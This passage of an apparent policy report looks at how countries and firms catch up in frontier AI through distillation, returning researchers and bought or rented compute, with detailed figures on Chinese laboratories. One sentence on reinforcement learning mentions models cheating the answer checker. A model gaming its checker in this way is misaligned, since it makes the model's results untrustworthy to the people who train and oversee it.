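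A student may also need to be bigger than its teacher. Many AI products wrap a model in a program that calls it repeatedly, compares its attempts and keeps the best. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, built such a system around a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. It solved 43.6 percent of a set of competition maths problems, with 85 model calls per problem. They then trained the same model on transcripts of the system's work, and its accuracy in a single attempt levelled off near 36 percent. A student with 4 billion parameters matched the system's accuracy.

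Gai and colleagues also proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, that a model of fixed depth cannot reproduce certain searches with only a short chain of reasoning. In their smaller experiments, longer reasoning helped in the same way as a larger model. A late entrant trying to copy a frontier company's coding agent may therefore need a larger model than the one in the product, or one that reasons for longer.

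Training on a stronger model's answers also takes skill. Interconnects reports many cases of a student model unexpectedly getting worse after training on a particular teacher's text, and calls the choice of teacher a research problem. Lambert says that teams building fully open reasoning datasets have found it very hard to switch to the strongest teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Two developers with different absorptive capacity can therefore buy the same answers and get very different results.

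### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models to customers in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), it accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said all three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Their prompts concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and long tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar attempts the same month, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

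Anthropic also argued that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress was not proof that export controls had failed, because it depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic has long supported chip controls and competes with these laboratories, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Still, the specific volumes and MiniMax's quick switch make the basic charge, that Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs, fairly credible.

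Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped build Ai2's Olmo models, accepted the charge but doubted its importance. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, while the comparable part of Olmo 3's training data was 20 billion tokens. He wrote that this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he did not consider it crucial.

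In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign groups, mainly in China, were extracting American models on an industrial scale. He conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities and compete on price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

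On July 22, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model, on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He called distillation legitimate when it produces smaller, more efficient models and unacceptable when it is covert and aims to steal American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that this distinction could let Washington punish particular Chinese companies without restricting open models in general. Kratsios did not explain how the government knew about the distillation, according to the trade site CyberScoop.

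A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable 5 had become public only two weeks before K3. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he wrote in a post quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Other critics noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

The reported volumes then grew. In September, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that seven Chinese laboratories had run distillation campaigns against Claude since February. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. On September 30, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but it offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot, according to Johnson (2026, *OpenAI reveals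 ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

### How much of Kimi K3 came from Claude?

Xian's joke is a good answer to the charge about Fable 5. Lambert agrees that the timing makes Fable 5 an unlikely teacher for K3, and Anthropic's September account describes campaigns aimed mainly at its older Opus models. But K3 could well have learned from other Claude models. The Opus models had been available for months, and Moonshot's exchanges from May to July overlap with the last stages of K3's development.

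Interconnects said in July that distillation had contributed "at most to a relatively small degree" to K3's quality. Lambert argues that copied text is most useful early in post-training, for starting off a skill that the student model lacks, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead. After that, developers still have much work to do, generating and filtering more data and running reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance than it used to.

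Reinforcement learning is hard to import because the model has to learn from its own attempts. A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that another model's text hinders learning at this stage. The difficult work is building varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating the checker. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that a pretrained model can learn to reason from reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher's examples, although less efficiently.

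Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, which would be one way to use a teacher model in reinforcement learning. Lambert thinks the volume was only enough to set up a small experiment, and that grading a full training run with the strongest models would cost too much.

Some evidence points the other way. K2 Think's developers in Abu Dhabi found that most of its gains came from worked solutions and few from reinforcement learning, so the balance may depend on how much a developer can spend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though it gave no figures. Lambert's estimate of the volume dates from February. At the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange that he assumed then, Moonshot's later exchanges would come to 230 billion to 575 billion tokens and Alibaba's to between 1.5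 trillion and 3.8 trillion. Much of that may never have been used for training, but the amounts are no longer small.

Lambert and the Zyphra researcher both build models using other models' outputs, so they have reasons to downplay distillation. Their technical argument is still stronger than the government's case, for which it published no evidence. Distillation probably made K3 cheaper and somewhat better at particular skills, and Moonshot's own engineering explains most of the rest. Only Moonshot could measure how much each contributed, by retraining the model without the copied text.

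### What a cut-off would cost

In the gap formula, (g − r) / k, distillation raises the copying rate k but doesn't change the follower's own research rate r. The follower could use the saved compute for more experiments, but its engineers don't learn from the copied answers how to find the next method.

Suppose, for illustration, that a third of a follower's copying rate comes from distilling closed models, and that the companies that make them stop the distillation. The eventual gap would grow by half, from 8 points to 12, and the lag would grow from seven months to about ten. These figures hold for any value of r, but followers would reach the new gap at very different speeds. After a year, a follower that does no research of its own would be nearly 11 points behind, and one that gains 12 points a year from its own research would be less than 9 behind.

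Chinese developers also have substitutes for distilling American models. The Zyphra researcher points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions, and that China has plenty of experts who could do this too. Its laboratories prefer to distil because it is cheaper and easier. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American teacher models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories, since companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have a lot of data from their own products.

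The effect would be greater if the leaders stopped selling their best models or sold them only to selected customers. Epoch AI lists such restrictions among the limits on distillation, and Anthropic has already restricted access to Mythos. Followers would then have to learn from the older, weaker models still on sale. The leaders would lose revenue, and Lambert doubts that any of them will soon stop offering paid access for developers.

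### Distillation by the three standards

Distillation suits a state that only wants to use a strong model. It can take an open-weight teacher, whose full output probabilities it can see, and train a smaller model in the skills it needs, to run on its own machines. This breaks no rules if the teacher's licence allows it, and Singapore has already done it with Qwen. The smaller model will know less than the teacher outside those skills. Anthropic says it also won't inherit the teacher's safeguards, and found that a distilled model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little on those subjects.

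Distillation is probably worth more to Korea than to China as a way to follow the leading developers. Interconnects says that the biggest gains go to developers that lack a full training pipeline for a skill, and the newest entrants have the least complete pipelines. But they still need their own pretrained model and engineers who can use the stronger model's answers, and the leading companies' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. A government-funded programme that depends on American chips has more to lose by ignoring those terms than a private laboratory in Beijing.

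Interconnects argues that a distilled model can lead. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A student model can surpass a particular teacher, especially if the student is larger or learns from several teachers and then from its own attempts. But Anthropic could do this with Sonnet because it owned the teacher and was also improving its methods. A follower that can only query an already released model from outside has to find the improvements itself, and by the time it does, the leader is usually training the next model.

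## Researchers who return, stay away or train at home

Copied answers don't teach a developer how to find the next method, but the people who know how can change employers or go home.

### What a researcher carries

Many ideas that improve a small model fail in a large one, and no laboratory has enough compute to test them all. An experienced researcher can guess which few are worth testing. That researcher has probably also seen large training runs go wrong. When a run stalls, the cause may be a faulty chip, a bad batch of data or a badly chosen setting. Few developers publish such problems, though Abu Dhabi's did. Somebody also has to decide when to stop hundreds of people experimenting and commit most of the company's chips to one design.

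Returning engineers mattered so much in chipmaking because every plant has to tune its manufacturing process afresh, and they had done it before. Software transfers more easily, since a training script does the same thing in Beijing as in San Francisco if the hardware is similar. This helps explain how quickly other laboratories reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method. People may have helped there too, as Epoch AI counts gossip and job moves among the ways such methods spread. AI know-how generally seems less tacit than chipmaking know-how. The hardest part to write down concerns working at large scale, which a team learns by running large experiments or by hiring someone who has.

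Job advertisements give some idea of how much experience companies think they need. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected openings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. These companies asked for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at the leading American companies. Part of the difference arises because the researchers counted campus recruitment, nearly 20 percent of the open engineering roles in China, as requiring no experience. Among postings that gave a figure, the Chinese average was 3.4 years.

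Companies that hire so many beginners and still stay within months of the frontier can't depend on a large supply of veterans from American laboratories. But they may hire beginners partly because veterans are scarce. The Chinese government also presses universities to place their graduates through campus recruitment. And a few experienced people can teach many inexperienced ones.

### Who stays and who goes home

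Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied where the best researchers work for the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. They traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Stan (2026), *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, reports that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States in 2025, compared with 27 percent in China and 46 percent in the United States in 2022.

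Ten thousand people is a broad definition of an elite, and the researchers supplied their own career histories. More importantly, OpenAI and Anthropic publish little of their work, so a count of conference authors probably misses many of the people who train frontier models. The evidence about those people is patchier. The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and a leaked list suggested that half of the first recruits to Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Both figures appear in 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article by Ma.

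In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on 100 researchers who had first degrees from China and were working at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing their training.

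The two studies are compatible because they cover different people. Researchers who had already settled in America mostly stayed, while more of the younger researchers never left China. According to 헤럴드경제's *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a Korean newspaper report, 69 percent of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China now work there, up from 57 percent in 2022. The Economist separately counted nearly 70 percent and found that about three-fifths had continued their studies in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*.

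Researchers who study and work in China do not bring back know-how from American laboratories. Much of the rise in China's share therefore reflects its own training system, which belongs to the later stage of building at home.

### Returnees at Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek

Only ten of Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers returned to China, but two of them founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory. When his doctoral adviser told an Apple executive that Yang was going back to China, the executive offered to let him work from Apple's Beijing office. Yang started Moonshot in 2023, and investors valued it at $35 billion in summer 2026. The story comes from 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家*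 (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg article.

Yang founded Moonshot before reasoning models existed, so he can't have brought home the method that most improved Moonshot's later models. He did bring research skill and a reputation. Guo Yichen, who studied at Berkeley and Harvard and now runs a start-up from Singapore and Beijing, told Bloomberg that investors, local governments, employees and customers in China all value such a background more than Silicon Valley does. A returnee can therefore raise money and attract staff more easily, which is important for a new company that has to buy compute.

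Others have moved more recently and from closer to the frontier. In early 2025 ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, to lead research at Seed, its model-building unit. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Personal reasons also matter. A researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and now works for Z.ai said on a podcast that he had come back for his wife.

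Returnees' knowledge then spreads between Chinese companies. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed over the past year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). One of them now runs Tencent's work on models that handle images as well as text.

DeepSeek has a reputation for building its models with home-trained staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tested this by tracing the careers of the people who signed its first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, covers 356 authors across seven papers. Zegart and Johnston could establish affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

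The reputation is therefore about half right. Thirty-one people signed all seven papers, and only ten of this core team are known to have worked or studied solely in China. Eighty authors had some American affiliation, and they are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China. But an affiliation can mean a doctorate or a short visit, so these records don't show how many of the 80 worked on a frontier model in the United States.

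DeepSeek's example suggests that a country with strong universities can build a good team mostly from people trained at home, with a minority who learned abroad. China took decades to build its universities, which awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 in the United States. A smaller country cannot build a comparable university system in the time it takes to buy chips.

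### Pay and the pull of compute

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. At DeepSeek they earn 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month, with two extra months' pay a year, or between $100,000 and $200,000 annually. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Top pay in China has risen quickly, and ChinaTechNews puts the largest annual packages at 20 million yuan, or $2.78 million. Ma gave pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as one reason researchers work in China, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

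Researchers also want chips to work with. Epoch AI argues that the laboratories with the most compute probably have the best people, because they can pay more. Their compute also lets them offer experiments that nobody else can run. Guo told Bloomberg that some fellow founders in China had given up and joined large companies for steady salaries and plentiful compute. A recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pretraining, so a returnee who wants to work on it has few employers to choose from.

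How many researchers return therefore depends partly on the supply of chips. American chip controls may keep some Chinese researchers in California who would otherwise go home, and a government that hopes to recruit its citizens from OpenAI needs a large cluster to offer them. But Yang and others went back despite the chip shortage, and home-trained graduates have fewer alternatives. Epoch AI also points out that researchers move in both directions, and that the San Francisco area gains from having so many competitors close together.

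A good researcher can help a follower state copy faster, by recognising which foreign methods are worth reproducing, and can also speed up the state's own research, which distillation does not do. These benefits continue if foreign access is cut off, because nobody can recall a researcher who has already moved, but knowledge of last year's methods soon becomes less valuable.

### Visas, grants and exit permits

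American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to come and less comfortable to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa restrictions and delays from 2018 onwards, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt the government had racially profiled them. The Trump administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main permit for skilled workers. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, according to a Stanford report covered by Fortune (2026).

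Even so, Ma and Yang's study found that the share of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2025. This could happen if arrivals from other countries also fell, or if Chinese researchers already there stayed longer than others. Ma recommends revoking an order from Trump's first term that kept out some Chinese graduate students. Researchers whom America turns away may join Chinese laboratories, so tight visa rules partly undo what chip controls are meant to achieve.

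China offers returnees money and housing. Shenzhen gives qualifying founders up to one million yuan (about $150,000), and a development zone in Beijing provides housing, offices and capital. China has also introduced a visa for foreign scientists, with less success. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese AI researchers working in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey, a figure it applies to foreigners. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (Prokerala, 2026) describes that person as moving from the United States to China, which could include returnees. The Straits Times' reading fits better with Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, where one researcher returned for about every nine who stayed.

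At the same time, Beijing has begun to restrict departures. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad, according to the Taiwanese news report *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026). On September 15 new rules allowed the authorities to stop people who might endanger China's industrial or technological security from leaving. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Officials had grown more worried about losing technology and people after Meta bought the Chinese-founded start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

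These limits may keep know-how in China, but they could also discourage people from returning. A researcher at Google who takes a senior job in Beijing may now need permission to attend a conference. Bloomberg warned that ambitious young people may leave before the rules apply to them.

Employment law affects how easily knowledge moves between companies. California's courts refuse to enforce almost all non-compete clauses, so a researcher can leave OpenAI for a rival at once, although trade-secret law forbids taking documents. Chinese law lets employers bar senior staff, and others who know their secrets, from joining a competitor for up to two years if they pay compensation. Legally, it is easier to leave an American laboratory for a Chinese one than to move between two Chinese ones. But researchers' moves from ByteDance to Tencent suggest that China's non-compete clauses don't stop many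 people.

### How few people it takes

Moonshot had about 300 employees in the spring of 2026, MiniMax more than 400 and Z.ai more than 1,000, according to Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026). These totals include staff who don't build models. DeepSeek's core team of 31 stayed the same size while the number of authors on its papers grew by more than half, so a few dozen experienced people may be enough to lead a much larger group of newer ones.

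Small movements of researchers therefore matter. About 34 percent of the researchers Ma and Yang traced, or roughly 3,500 people, work in the United States. If 38 percent of them have Chinese first degrees, the share an earlier study found for 2022, that is about 1,300 people. DeepSeek's core team would be equal in size to little more than 2 percent of that group. The estimate is crude, because most conference authors have never run a large training job. But even if the United States kept 97 percent of its Chinese researchers, enough could leave to staff a new laboratory's core. Stopping people from taking know-how abroad would require near-perfect retention, which no country has.

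Korea has fewer people to draw on, though its universities are improving fast. It came fourth among countries in Ma and Yang's study, and the university KAIST rose from 15th to third among institutions. Korean researchers write excellent papers, but few employers in the country have let them train a very large model. The government's matching money for foreign recruitment would help only a little. A team that received the full 2 billion won a year and matched it would have about $3 million, enough to pay eight junior researchers at OpenAI's rates or one of China's best-paid specialists. The 10,000 chips planned for the frontier programme may do more to bring Koreans home.

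Many of India's AI researchers work abroad. In 2019 India supplied 11 percent of the researchers at American institutions in Sheehan and Zhuang's data, as many as Europe did. It therefore has many potential returnees, but so far it offers them little work comparable to what they do abroad. Taiwan's AI developers compete for engineers with TSMC and the rest of the chip industry, as well as with employers in California.

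The Gulf states have few citizens in the field to bring home, so they hire foreigners. Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, came to Abu Dhabi from Carnegie Mellon. A hired team can build a model as well as a returning one, as K2 Think V2 showed, but its members have fewer ties to the country and may leave if they are offered more chips elsewhere.

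## Buying, renting and replacing compute

A researcher who comes home from a leading laboratory needs chips to work on. A late entrant can buy foreign chips, rent time on chips abroad or make its own. Buying AI chips differs in several ways from buying chipmaking machines, which Samsung and TSMC imported to build their industries.

| What the country acquires | What its engineers learn | Who can cut the supply | How fast it ages |
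|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | How to run a factory and improve its process | A few machine makers and their governments | Slowly |
| Foreign AI chips | How to run large clusters and train models, but nothing about making chips | Nvidia, its few rivals and the US government, though delivered chips keep working | Quickly |
| Rented time on chips abroad | How to train models | The data centre's owner or its government, even halfway through a project | Not at all, if the renter can move to newer chips |
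| Home-made AI chips | Chip design, manufacturing and cluster building | Foreign suppliers of machines, memory and parts | Quickly, from a starting point already years behind |

Ageing affects cost the most. SMIC still makes advanced processors on lithography machines that are a generation old, but AI chips lose their value for frontier work much sooner. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, a country that buys one large cluster and then stops has 38 percent of its original share of the world's compute after a year and 15 percent after two.

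Renting avoids this problem and is cheaper for a single project. An hour on one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that rate, renting 1,000 of them for 90 days would cost about $15.5 million. Buying them would cost roughly $40 million, before any spending on buildings, networking and power, so buying becomes cheaper only after at least eight months of continuous use.

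Leading AI companies also rent their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A late entrant can also learn to pretrain on rented chips. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon 180B model on up to 4,096 chips rented from Amazon. But OpenAI rents mostly from American companies under its own government, while a late entrant that rents abroad depends on a foreign one. Moonshot, which rents abroad, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses that access. A US rule of November 2026 made that risk real.

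### What a thousand chips can train

The compute that a cluster delivers is easy to estimate. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, can perform 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to the specifications on Lenovo Press. This is the dense rate. The same table lists a rate twice as high for calculations that skip zeros in a fixed pattern, but ordinary training can't use it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the most that 1,000 chips could do is

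1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations

No training run reaches this maximum, because chips wait for data from one another, break down, and stand idle while engineers restart a failed run. Assuming the run achieves 40 percent of the maximum, the total is about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. At 30 percent it is 5 × 10²⁴, and at 50 percent nearly 9 × 10²⁴. Engineers who can train with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek has done, may get up to twice as many operations from the same chips.

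This is enough to train a respectable model. Abu Dhabi's K2-V2, with 70 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, by the rule of thumb that pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴.

Frontier training is more within reach of late entrants than most outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40 percent utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 14,000 B200s. Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could do such a run, since each is considerably faster than a B200.

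Kaplan's figure is an upper limit, and some of the models took much less. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that it also covers post-training. But the figure is only for "most" of the models, and another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, suspects that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

Training methods matter as much as chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A late entrant would need Anthropic's methods to get the same model from the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, estimates that efficiency improves six-fold a year. At that rate, an entrant using year-old methods would need six times as much compute, or about 85,000 B200s for 90 days.

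### Experiments and users

Final training runs took from under a tenth to almost a quarter of research compute at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. If a country with 1,000 B200s devoted between a tenth and a fifth of their time to final runs, each 90-day run would require 15 to 30 months of the cluster's time, most of it for experiments. Over that period, the frontier would gain 17 to 35 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its recent pace. A country that is good at copying can skip some of the experiments, though nobody knows how many.

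Hiring more researchers makes up for only some of the missing compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that each depends on the other, because people need chips to test their ideas and the chips are wasted without good ideas to test. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

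By this formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good staff progresses at a little over a third of the leader's speed. It would need 6.6 times as many researchers to keep up. The exponents are guesses, but they show why a country can't fill the gap with returnees alone.

Serving users takes most of the rest. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running its products for around a billion people. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and about $2.7 billion on serving customers. Z.ai spent only about 5 percent of its compute money on serving, and MiniMax about 20 percent. Releasing open weights may help keep those shares low, because other companies then pay to run the models. A government that wants every hospital and ministry to use its national model has to budget for the chips to run it,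 and can't assume that foreign companies will pay for them.

Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half. A late entrant with money and permission can therefore find chips to rent, though it has to outbid companies whose budgets are growing faster. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

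### Who trains on the new national clusters

Several governments have decided to buy compute on a large scale. In May 2025 G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, agreed to build a one-gigawatt complex called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. That November the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Humain also agreed to build a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI.

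These purchases are large even by Chinese standards. Each GB300 provides about as much compute as 2.5 of Nvidia's older H100s, so one licence for 35,000 chips covers the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates slightly less than that for one of the largest AI data centres in China.

The main users of the biggest Gulf sites will be American companies. The host country earns rent, gains experience in running data centres and acquires some influence over its tenants, but it doesn't get their model weights or training methods. The models that Abu Dhabi's own institutes train need far less compute. In principle, 35,000 chips could do all the pretraining for one of them, K2-V2, in about two days.

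The Gulf is therefore short of experienced teams and research programmes that could keep a large cluster busy. The owner of an idle cluster has a strong reason to rent it out, and the owner of a busy one may too. SpaceX, for example, trains its own models but now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Korea is more likely to use its chips itself. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. About 50,000 were for government projects, up to 50,000 each for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and around 60,000 for the internet company Naver. Naver has trained its own language models for years, but Samsung and Hyundai planned to use many of their chips to run factories and develop vehicles. That strengthens Korean industry without producing a frontier model, so counting all 260,000 chips would overstate Korea's capacity to train one several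 times over.

India spreads its chips more widely. Its national AI programme gathered about 38,000 chips in private data centres and subsidises the hourly price for start-ups and universities. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, to build a national model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about three and a half times the compute in the 1,000-chip example above, enough for a serious pretraining run but for little of the experimentation that a leading laboratory would do first.

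Another option is a shared national supercomputer, as in Switzerland. Swiss public universities trained Apertus, the open model that Singapore has adapted, on Alps, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. Weather forecasters and physicists also use the machine. A public cluster like this can help many engineers learn to pretrain models, because the universities that use it also publish their methods.

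### How far behind China is

Among late entrants, China has the largest AI industry and the best-documented compute shortage. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, but the figures cover periods of different length. MiniMax spent about $180 million in nine months and Z.ai about $192 million in six. At those rates, the two would have spent about $620 million over a full year, against Anthropic's $6.8 billion. Anthropic's spending would then be about 11 times theirs for all compute and seven times theirs for research compute alone.

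These two companies are not typical, however. They are small independent laboratories whose accounts are public because they have listed on the stock exchange. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the largest tenant in China's data centres leases about a fifth of the national capacity. They count more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026. China has plenty of buildings and electricity but lacks good chips.

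Cottier and Bye bought satellite pictures of Horinger, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, counted the cooling units on the roofs and calculated the servers' power from how much heat those units could remove. They then used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips filled the racks. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to 81,000 H100s. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, H100 equivalents are calculated by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which ignores differences in memory and software.

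Huawei started clearing the land for its Horinger site in China in October 2023 and began using the first building in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Horinger's capacity could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but by then the gap with the largest American sites will probably be wider.

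A country's total compute matters more than the size of any one site, because developers can divide much of their work between sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent. This fivefold gap is much smaller than the one between the Horinger and Colossus 2 sites. Chinese companies can also rent some of the compute located abroad, which narrows the practical gap further.

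### China's own chips

To finish moving from imported to domestic compute, a late entrant would have to make its own AI chips, and China is the only one trying to do so at scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much larger because each Ascend is slower. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

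Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. One cause is a shortage of lithography machines, which Epoch AI expects to keep the Chinese chipmaker SMIC at 5-nanometre-class processes or older until at least 2030. The more immediate obstacle is the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. China's CXMT has only recently begun to make it in quantity.

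Huawei avoided the shortage by importing parts. A teardown of its 910C chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. A Chinese-designed chip can depend on foreign suppliers as much as a Korean tanker built from Scottish drawings did. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

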